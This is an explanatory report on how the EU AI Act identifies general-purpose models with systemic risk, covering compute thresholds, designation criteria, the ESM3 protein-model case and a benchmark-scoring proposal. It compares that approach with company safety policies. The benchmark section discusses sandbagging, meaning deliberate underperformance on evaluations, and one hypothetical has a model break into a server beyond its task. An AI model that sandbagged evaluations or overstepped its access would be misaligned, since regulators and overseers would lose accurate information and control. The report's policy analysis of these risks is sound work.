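# High-impact and systemic-risk AI models in law, and dangerous-capability evaluation in company safety policies

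## Two ways of deciding which AI models need special rules

Governments and AI companies both treat some AI models more strictly than others, but they choose those models differently. The European Union does this mainly through its 2024 AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers whose models have "high-impact capabilities" (roughly, abilities on a par with the best existing models) and pose "systemic risk" to society. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their own safety policies. They run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test new models for particular dangerous abilities, and their policies set out the safeguards required if a model has those abilities.

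Suppose a developer has trained a large language model, a program that answers questions, writes code and works through long tasks, and wants to sell it across Europe. An official at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, wants to know whether it is among the most advanced and could do harm on the scale of a whole society. The official can start with the amount of computing used in training, without testing the model on pathogens. The developer's safety team wants to know, more narrowly, whether the model would give a novice real help with a biological weapon beyond what a search engine and a textbook offer. Finding out takes biologists, test questions and perhaps a trial with volunteers. The two assessments can differ, because a model can be among the most advanced and still add little to a novice's chances.

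Both questions already affect what companies and regulators do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

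### Models, systems and training compute

The EU rules apply to "general-purpose AI models". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines these as models that display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. In *General-purpose AI models*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts a specialised model that spots faulty components on a production line with a general-purpose model, which developers train on very large amounts of data with no single task in mind.

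Under recital 97 of the Act (online edition, *AI Act Documents*), a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model inside it may also be part of a law firm's drafting tool and a bank's help desk, both built by other companies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that the boundary matters because laws such as the AI Act are meant to give model providers and system providers different duties. However the boundary is defined, a gap remains, because regulators classify the model, while most people encounter the harm in a system, after someone has added tools, instructions and filters and a few million people have started using it.

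To classify a model without testing it, regulators need something they can count, and EU lawmakers chose training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. For language models, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. A hundredth of that, 10²³ FLOP, is the Commission's sign that a model is general-purpose at all, provided it can generate text, audio, images or video. CADE's *European Commission issues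 guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives both figures in its summary of the Commission's guidelines of July 2025.

With that proviso, a definition written with chatbots in mind may miss some of the models most relevant to concerns about biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt models of this type to many tasks. But its output is a molecular structure, so it seems to fall outside the Commission's rule of thumb regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

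Compute is also only a proxy for ability. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer during use. The extra compute during use adds nothing to the training total.

### Risk, and what a test of a model can show about it

"Risk" in Article 3 means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and Bengio and colleagues define it in the same way. No test of a model measures that directly. For the biological weapon, a very rough breakdown would be

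probability of an attack = probability that someone tries × probability that they succeed, given the model's help

An evaluation is relevant to only part of the second factor, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and some luck. The first factor depends on who the potential attackers are and what they want. Severity depends on the pathogen and how well hospitals and public-health agencies respond.

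Testers can measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task when they have the model as well as their other resources. Suppose 5 in 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with ordinary internet access, and 15 in 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate. To estimate risk in the Act's sense, someone must also estimate how many people would try and how many would die, which the experiment doesn't measure.

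A model's capabilities are also only one of the things that make it dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary code that shows providers how to meet their duties under the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which *AI Act Documents* also publishes, distinguishes capabilities from propensities and affordances. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as offensive hacking or evading human oversight. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as inventing facts, discriminating, or acting without reasonable regard to legal duties. Affordances are what its surroundings let it do, given the tools and computing power within its reach and how closely people supervise it. The Code groups affordances with other features of a model's setting, such as the number of its users.

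An AI model's capabilities, propensities and affordances can all affect how much harm it does. The ability to write working attack code is a capability, which a model has whether or not anyone asks for such code. If a user requests a routine software update and the model breaks into a neighbouring server to finish it, the model shows a harmful propensity. It can break in only if the operator has given it network access, which is an affordance. A tester who measures only capabilities can miss a good deal. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* uses a model's tendency to hallucinate as its example of a propensity. Hallucination is not a dangerous skill, but it can do damage wherever people rely on the model's answers. Affordances can also change after the test, when a customer gives the model a new tool.

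### Where the two approaches came from

Company safety policies came first. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. In these policies, both companies promise that if tests show a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, they will put stronger safeguards in place before going further.

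The practice spread at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. The companies set these thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" that could include their home governments.

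At the same summit, 27 nations made a looser promise to work on shared thresholds, including for AI help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More organisations had joined the company commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

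EU lawmakers came to regulate the same models by a different route. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI into unacceptable, high and limited risk. That scheme suits a program with a known purpose, such as screening job applicants, but is harder to apply to a model with a very wide range of possible uses. The Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models before the Act became law, so the final Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it.

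The Seoul commitments and the AI Act, both public by the summer of 2024, share nearly the same phrase. The Seoul signatories defined "frontier AI" as general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Article 3 of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The companies use their definition to decide which models to assess, then use a separate threshold, tied to a specific danger, to decide which ones need more protection. Under the Act, by contrast, a model that matches the most advanced ones already meets much of the test for the stricter rules.

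### What "systemic" and "high-impact" mean in different places

The word "systemic" comes from finance, where it refers to failures that spread. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea through research on the bank runs of the 1930s, when the collapse of local banks set off failures across the financial system. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, concerns breakdowns "in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". After the 2008 financial crisis, the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz refined it to cumulative losses that pass along a chain of institutions or markets. On all of these accounts, the danger comes from the connections between institutions, so even a medium-sized bank can be a systemic risk if enough others depend on it.

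In the AI Act, "systemic risk" is a legal category that applies to the model. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The European Commission's questions and answers shorten this to "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. In the Code of Practice, the potential to set off chain reactions is a contributing feature of a systemic risk, but not an essential one.

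Hacker and colleagues object that this contradicts decades of research in fields such as finance, which focuses on interactions between components rather than the properties of single ones. They are right about the history of the word, but it is less clear whether the new usage makes the law worse, because a legislature may have good practical reasons to supervise a short list of powerful models first. They accept such reasons and ask only that the Act separate the choice of which models to cover from the definition of systemic risk. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the term in yet another way. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks that include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections.

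The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risk" in nearly the opposite sense to the AI Act. For Bengio and colleagues, systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy. They write in the glossary that these risks arise from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities", and they note that the EU uses the term differently. They discuss job losses and the erosion of human autonomy as systemic risks, and they put biological weapons under malicious use. In the Code of Practice, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks come first among the specified systemic risks. Job losses are not on that list, although "economic security" is among the broader examples that providers must consider, alongside major accidents, critical sectors and democratic processes.

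The term "high-impact" causes similar confusion because its meaning differs between EU and South Korean law. In the EU it describes a model's capabilities relative to the best models of the day, while in South Korea's AI Basic Act it refers to an AI system's use in fields such as health care or energy. A simple diagnostic program in a hospital could therefore count as high-impact in South Korea even if its capabilities were far below the EU standard. The closest EU term to the Korean one is "high-risk", which is part of the AI Act's separate rules for systems.

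Anyone who singles out some AI models for special rules has to answer four questions. First, which models do the rules cover? They could cover the most advanced models, every model above some amount of compute, or any model that can do a particular dangerous thing. Second, what harm counts? It could be limited to catastrophes or also include slow damage to elections. Third, how do testers use laboratory scores to judge risk in the real world? Fourth, who checks the result? A company that applies its own policy is evaluating itself unless it lets outsiders check.

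## The EU's legal test for high-impact capabilities

Article 3(64) of the AI Act sets the test for which models to cover by comparing them with the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition contains no benchmark or minimum score, so a company lawyer could not tell from the definition alone whether it covered the company's next model. Articles 51 and 52 make the comparison usable, mostly by replacing it with a numerical threshold.

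### Two ways into the category

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a general-purpose model can become a systemic-risk model. It can have high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Or the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

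The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave the choice of tools to later legislation. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) reports that a pool of outside experts did preparatory work on benchmarks and other methods for categorising models from September 2024 to June 2025. In the meantime, under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

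Legally, a model trained with less compute than the presumption's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can still have high-impact capabilities. A model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and equalled the best in the world would meet the definition. But the European Commission says in its published answers that it does not expect providers to notify it of models below the threshold, or to follow the safety and security duties for them, unless it has designated the model. In practice, the first route therefore depends almost entirely on the compute threshold, and a very capable model that needed little compute is covered only if the Commission notices and designates it.

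Officials decide whether to designate a model using the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces. They consider the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute, which they can estimate from cost, time or energy use. They also consider the types of input and output the model handles and its performance in evaluations, including how many tasks it can do without extra training, how autonomously it works and what tools it has. The other two criteria concern the model's reach, namely its number of registered end-users and its impact on the EU market. The Commission presumes that this impact is high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

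The Commission has to assess the criteria together, so having ten thousand business customers does not by itself make a model a systemic-risk model. It is unclear whether reach alone could ever justify a designation. Recital 111 of the Act refers to high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which seems to allow the designation of a popular but mediocre model. But the Act's definition of systemic risk requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which suggests that reach is not enough. Hacker and colleagues also read Annex XIII narrowly, as still tied to the most advanced models. The guidelines are not binding on such points, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

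### What counts towards 10²⁵

Suppose a company trains two models on 15 trillion tokens each. The first has 100 billion parameters and the second has 120 billion. The usual formula gives

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

6 × (120 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The smaller model is below the threshold and the larger one is above it, although the difference in what they can do may be slight. Any numerical threshold has this problem. The European Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a provider acting in good faith could put either model on the wrong side. An estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ could represent a true figure from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, and an estimate of 1.08 × 10²⁵ could represent one from about 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵.

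The formula also covers only the training run, while the Act's threshold applies to all the compute that developers use to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning (further training for particular skills or behaviour) and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model). If the company has another 100-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens and uses the best tenth as part of the 15 trillion, the writing adds about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because writing a token takes roughly 2 × N operations, a third of what training on it takes. Under the guidelines, the company must count all of this compute, including what was used to write the nine-tenths it discarded. This brings the smaller model's total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also above the threshold.

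If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the company could leave out the compute used to generate it. It can also leave out compute for safety tests and for failed experiments whose only result was what its staff learned. The exclusion for distillation matters more. Developers distill a model by training it on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model, and the compute used to train the parent doesn't count, even if the same company built both. A distilled model may therefore have much of its parent's ability but a much smaller official compute total, which makes compute a particularly poor guide to how its capabilities rank against those of other models.

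Providers can estimate training compute from hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. The Commission's example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. On those figures, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the first and broadest stage of training) as a single model, whatever the versions are called. Further training can therefore push a model over the compute threshold after its release. The same rule can also delay a provider's duties. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission acknowledges that a version released now may still qualify for the later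 deadline if it comes from an old enough training run.

A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it does, and the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. Most fine-tuning by customers uses far less compute than that.

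### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs and reserve computing capacity well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main run starts. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before there is anything to test. The provider reports its estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how it calculated the figure.

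The provider can use the same notification to argue that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced, regardless of the compute used to train it. As evidence, the European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, training methods and expected use of tools. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Officials also consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so the presumption should be easier to rebut for a model trained with 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP than for one trained with ten times that.

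The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

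Good safeguards don't exempt a model from the systemic-risk category. Hacker and colleagues argue that Article 51 should be read to make high-impact capabilities necessary but not sufficient, since otherwise a leading model with near-perfect guardrails would count as systemically risky even if it posed no such risk. The Commission answers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which its provider is managing. The Commission seems to have the better argument on guardrails, because the extra duties include keeping risks under control throughout the model's life. A provider exempted because of its safeguards would no longer have that duty to maintain them.

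A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. Each request must give reasons that have arisen since the last decision. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider for failing to notify.

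### A standard that moves

The models that count as "most advanced" change from year to year. The Commission accepts this, and writes in the guidelines that it does not consider the definition "to refer to a fixed level of capabilities".

A model that is among the world's best in 2025 might be able to talk a novice through several difficult steps in growing a dangerous virus. If a dozen newer models can do far more by 2027, the older model no longer matches the most advanced ones, so on the wording of Article 3(64) it no longer has high-impact capabilities, but it is just as useful to the novice as before. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem", because new models push older ones out of the classification even though neither the risks nor the way people use them have changed. They add that if progress stalled and many models had similar capabilities, it would be hard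 to say which counted as the most advanced. The EU's rules for large online platforms largely avoid this problem because their threshold is a number of users and doesn't depend on what other platforms do.

In an earlier set of answers, the European Commission said that the list of systemic-risk models may change with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models", which is a reason for letting the standard move. This reasoning is plausible for some dangers. If a model can find a certain kind of software flaw, defenders can use it or its successors to find and repair such flaws, and after a few years the old model may be much less of a threat. The reasoning is less convincing for biological weapons. Vaccines and screening of DNA orders may improve, but nothing guarantees that they will keep pace with new models.

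In practice, old models may leave the category more slowly than the definition implies. A model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays above it, and the presumption remains. If a provider contests the presumption, the Commission looks at whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, so the provider cannot wait for competitors to overtake it before sending its notice. Article 52 provides for later reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. By contrast, a company that trains a model in 2027 with the abilities of the best 2025 models could argue from the start that its model falls short of the current leaders. The Commission's reading of the definition would support that argument, however dangerous the 2025 models were.

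Raising the compute threshold would have a broader effect, because every model between the old and new thresholds would at once lose the presumption of high-impact capabilities.

### The dispute over the threshold

There is pressure to raise the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold because it is fixed while the capabilities of the most advanced models keep rising. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to train models at the threshold, but the number of developers at the front does not grow to match. In earlier answers, the Commission estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros and attributed systemic-risk models to "a handful of companies". The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk models. Requiring detailed risk assessments and outside evaluators is reasonable for 15 large companies, but harder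 to justify for a much longer list that includes firms well behind the leaders.

The number of models above the threshold is uncertain. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that relays figures from the research group Epoch AI, reported 12 "notable" models above it based on April 2026 data. The website's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the count above 30. An increase that large in a month more likely reflects different ways of counting than many new models. Neither figure counts models in the legal sense, since several named releases can come from one pre-training run. An authoritative number would have to come from the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date, subject to trade secrets.

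According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, and it planned to brief the member states in September 2025.

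The threshold should rise as more developers cross it if its purpose is to identify the leading developers, but fall if its purpose is to catch every model above some level of danger, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Recital 111 cites algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as grounds for adjusting the threshold but doesn't specify a direction. Article 51(3) requires thresholds that "reflect the state of the art", which better suits the purpose of identifying the leaders. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure used in some other laws, both of the company's models in the example above would fall well below it and no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

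Hacker and colleagues want the Act to separate the question of which models it covers from the definition of systemic risk. They object less to the threshold itself than to its use in defining that risk. They would let lawmakers limit the heavier duties by compute, benchmark score, release date or company size, as long as falling below the cutoff did not imply that a model cannot cause systemic risk. They note that people have used image generators well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures.

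Under their proposal, the Commission could keep 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold. The proposal would mainly affect hard cases below it. At present, an official who wants to designate a harmful but technically ordinary model has to argue that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the best models in the world. If the two questions were separated, the official could argue about the harm instead.

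The Commission has been slow to decide whether to change the compute threshold. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from that February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although he expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

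### ESM3, a biological model below the line

The power to designate models is meant to catch dangerous ones that the compute threshold misses. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) examines whether it could catch ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in what is missing. Scientists can use it to screen thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters only through an online service with safety filters.

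Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and did no experiments to check them. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Whether the Act can cover ESM3 matters either way, because if it can't, it probably can't cover a more dangerous successor.

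ESM3 can be a systemic-risk model only if it is a general-purpose model, and the Act is ambiguous about whether it is. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in the usual way, as general enough. The smallest ESM3 model meets that description. ESM3 also performs several distinct tasks, such as predicting structures, labelling functions and generating new sequences, but they all concern proteins. The Act doesn't explain whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough. Recital 99's examples of the content that general-purpose models generate are text, audio, images and video.

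The guidelines suggest that ESM3, like AlphaFold 3, falls outside the rules, because their rule of thumb covers models that generate language, images or video. The European Commission says it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. This suggests that it meant human language rather than protein sequences, which are also strings of letters. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include one trained specifically to model weather or physical systems.

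Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines leave little room for ESM3 to count as a general-purpose model, but they may be giving the rule of thumb too much weight. The Commission accepts in the guidelines that a model which fails the rule can still be general-purpose in exceptional cases, if it is in fact general and competent at a wide range of distinct tasks. An official who thought protein design broad enough could apply that exception to ESM3 without amending the guidelines.

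The compute figures need some care as well. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the smallest version, ten times the 10²³ line for general-purpose models. They also report that it has 1.4 billion parameters and that its training data came to 771 billion tokens, which gives

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (771 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

To reach that figure, the developer would have had to train the downloadable version on the same data about 165 times. The figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better, since a single pass through the data would take about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the figure is for that larger version, the one that anyone can download, without filters, falls below even the lower threshold for general-purpose models.

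The Commission could designate ESM3 despite its low compute once it had accepted the model as general-purpose, because the second route doesn't depend on the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Annex XIII lists "biological sequences" as an example of the inputs and outputs to consider, and refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each type. That wording would let officials compare ESM3 with the best protein models instead of with chatbots, and Qureshi and colleagues cite peer-reviewed work that presents ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design. The obstacle is the earlier question of whether ESM3 is general-purpose, because Article 51 doesn't cover specialised models, however dangerous they are.

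Qureshi and colleagues say the quickest remedy is for the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing text. They would prefer that it also revise the guidelines, for instance to recognise generality within a specialised field, which it can do on its own authority. Amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria would be more robust but would require a full legislative process. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), although these controls would do little to restrict someone already inside the EU. Under any of these options, EvolutionaryScale could not recall the copies of the smallest model that people have already downloaded.

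## Measuring high-impact capabilities with benchmarks

The AI Act does not specify which benchmarks officials should use to evaluate high-impact capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models under the same conditions. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, describe how a regulator could use several benchmarks together. The Joint Research Centre published the study that October, but it represents the three researchers' views rather than the Commission's.

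Under one proposal, the regulator would choose a handful of general benchmarks, combine a model's results into one score, and compare it with the score of a reference model. A model that matched or beat the reference would be classed as having high-impact capabilities. The method doesn't use training compute, so it could also identify a leading model that was trained with little compute.

### How the score works

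Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrate the method on 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. GPQA-diamond contains science questions that can each take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a larger mathematics set, and HumanEval tests programming. For real use, they would add parts of SWE-Bench Verified and MLE-Bench, in which the model works as an agent on software and machine-learning projects.

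The results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the others, so much of the table is redundant. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to summarise such a table. With only two benchmarks, each model could be plotted as a dot, and the dots would form a long, narrow cloud. PCA draws a line along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is its score. With four benchmarks, PCA does the same in four dimensions. Statisticians call the line the first principal component, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability.

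They first put the benchmarks on a common scale. From each result x they subtract the benchmark's average m, then divide by s, a measure of how widely the results vary. If c is the weight that PCA gives to a benchmark, then

score = sum over all benchmarks of c × (x − m) / s

The values of c, m and s stay the same once the table is complete, so the formula reduces to

score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

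where P, G, L and H are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. After the rescaling, the four benchmarks count almost equally, with shares between 23% and 26%. The score accounts for 69% of the variation in the table. The rest consists of differences between models that a single number can't express.

For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which sets the threshold at 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reach that threshold, but only two would reach one set by OpenAI's o1-preview. PCA can rank the models but can't determine which count as "most advanced", so the regulator would have to choose the reference model on legal and policy grounds.

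### A model that wins on two benchmarks and still falls short

Suppose a company's new model beats GPT-4o in mathematics and, narrowly, in programming, but does worse on the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | New model | Effect on score, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 66% | −0.20 |
| GPQA-diamond | 43.9% | 41% | −0.09 |
| MATH-level-5 | 47.6% | 56% | +0.19 |
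| HumanEval | 90.2% | 91% | +0.02 |

Its score is

2.60 × 0.66 + 3.27 × 0.41 + 2.30 × 0.56 + 1.98 × 0.91 − 5.25 ≈ 0.90

GPT-4o scores 0.98 with the same rounded weights, so the new model falls short of the reference. It would exceed the reference if it scored three percentage points higher on GPQA-diamond, or about six more correct answers out of 198.

Similarly, in the real data, Mistral Large beat GPT-4o by eight percentage points in mathematics but ended up with a score of 0.94. To test how stable such results are, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors to every benchmark result, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The overall ranking hardly changed. Its Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.97, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. But errors of that size typically move a model's score by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between Mistral Large and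 GPT-4o. The method is therefore much better at ranking a long list of models than at deciding close cases, which are the ones providers would dispute.

The demonstration also includes some bad data, as Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from last because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a higher mathematics result than o1-preview. This may be because a few entries are statistical estimates that fill gaps in the table. A regulator would need much more reliable data before basing legal duties on the weights.

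### Keeping the test current and honest

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a group of experts from several disciplines oversee the choice of benchmarks. The benchmarks should be widely accepted, diverse and publicly available, and should take no more than roughly $1,000 and three days of one person's work to run. They would test in stages to avoid running the full set on weaker models. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, for example, would need no further tests.

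Under the proposal, the benchmarks, threshold, list of models and testing instructions would be updated every six months, which would put the Act's moving standard on a timetable. The best models improve substantially in that time. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024 they have gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks. That is about seven points every six months, nearly as much as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about eight points.

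A provider that wanted to avoid the extra duties might make its model do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the result, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to expose cheating. The regulator could also keep some questions secret. If the regulator got a substantially better result than the provider did, using the provider's stated methods, the regulator's result would count.

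They also expect reputation to discourage sandbagging, because customers see a low score as a sign of a poor model. That is plausible for question-and-answer tests with fixed instructions, but less convincing for agent tests, where results depend heavily on the software around the model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified with a simple setup, while the best public setup with the same model reached 62.2%. A company could advertise the higher figure and report the lower one to the regulator without falsifying either. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator supply the agent software itself, which would remove most of that freedom.

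### Saturated benchmarks and their replacements

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. All four benchmarks in the formula are now effectively saturated. OpenAI's o3-mini had already scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5 in the study's table. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted curves to the best results up to December 2025, and the curve for GPQA-diamond levels off at about 92%. VentureBeat reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its general index.

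Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models came within one percentage point of its ceiling. If the ceiling were 100%, this rule could keep GPQA-diamond in use long after it had stopped being informative. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that faulty questions can prevent models from scoring above some point below 100% except by luck. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases, which it would probably have to do often.

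*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes Artificial Analysis' current general index, version 5.0.1, which includes none of Hobbhahn and colleagues' six example benchmarks. Most of the index's nine tests involve long tasks. In one, models work through simulated business projects with thousands of source files, and in another they write changes to open-source software. Artificial Analysis sets the weights itself, giving a quarter each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a similar option, in which the regulator sets the weights without PCA, because more people would understand it.

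Artificial Analysis revised its index in June, August and September 2026 before moving to version 5. A regulator could hardly change a legal test that often, because a provider might start a training run under one version and finish it under another.

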